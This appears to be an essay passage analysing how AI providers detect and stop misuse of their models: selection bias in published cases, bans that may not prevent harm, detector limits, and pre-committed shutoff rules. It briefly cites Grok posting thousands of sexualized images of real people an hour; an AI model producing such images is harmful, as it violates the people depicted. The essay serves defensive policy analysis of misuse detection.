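Suppose a provider faces 1,000 fraud schemes in a year. It stops 900 on the first day, outsiders discover 60 after two months, and nobody ever finds the other 40. The news covers only the 60, so readers conclude that the provider takes two months to notice fraud, although it usually stops fraud on the first day. The news reports would be the same for a provider that stopped only 100 schemes on the first day, if outsiders discovered 60 after two months and nobody found the other 840.

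We can't tell from the public cases how often misuse is detected late. They leave out schemes that providers stopped quietly, which makes detection look slower than it is, and schemes nobody has found, which makes it look faster. It isn't obvious which omission is larger.

Providers choose which of their own cases to publish, and they can't easily prove that a ban prevented anything. When Anthropic closed the accounts of biologists who had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work, it may have stopped early work on a weapon or only a grant proposal. Stopping the espionage campaign was a partial success at best, since some of the break-ins had already worked. Outside security firms brought AkiraBot's spam and the Mexican breach to providers' attention, after months in the first case and weeks or months in the second.

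A ban that looks like successful early detection may not have prevented any harm. At the end of 2025, the ban on the Tumbler Ridge account would have looked like a success. The system had found a user describing violence, people had reviewed the conversations, the company had closed the account, and there was no known victim. If a provider counts its bans as harms prevented, the count will include people who opened another account.

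Hindsight also makes the warnings in the attacker's account seem obvious. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to see the other accounts that OpenAI reviewed that month, including those whose owners wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. A company could help by publishing the dates of each stage for every serious case it confirmed in a given period, or for a random sample, without leaving out the cases it handled badly.

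### Which delays a better detector would shorten

A better detector helps most when the evidence is already in the log and nobody has noticed it. The Mexican breach is the clearest example. The attacker breached roughly one agency a week, so an alert and a ban in the first week might have spared most of the nine, unless the attacker had moved to another account or another company's model. The dating scam may be similar, but without the date of the first alert we can't tell how much of its duration was due to slow detection and how much to slow review.

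When early requests look exactly like legitimate ones, the provider can't detect misuse until more revealing evidence appears. It can shorten this wait by combining evidence across sessions and accounts, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign and with the spam network it found through Clio.

When a provider has a long backlog of alerts to review, cutting false alarms may stop misuse sooner than raising alerts faster, because fewer false alarms mean a shorter queue.

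Detection can also help with banned users who return, but much of that work is matching names, payment cards and devices. Behavioural evidence becomes useful when a person changes all of these but keeps the same habits. A provider would also need to start looking as soon as it bans someone, instead of waiting until the person does something alarming on a new account.

A detector shortens the decision stage least. X already had enough evidence that Grok was undressing people in images. The OpenAI staff who debated the Tumbler Ridge account could already read its conversations, and they disagreed about what the company should do. A detector could at most have given them a better estimate of the risk, which would probably still have been very uncertain because shootings are so rare.

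Providers can shorten this stage by making some decisions in advance. In December, X could have set a fixed rule that if Grok posted more than a certain number of sexualized images of real people in an hour, image editing would switch off until someone had investigated. The rule would sometimes interrupt harmless use, but staff could switch the feature back on within the hour. Grok was posting thousands of such images an hour, so even a very high limit would have triggered the rule on the first day the surge reached that level.
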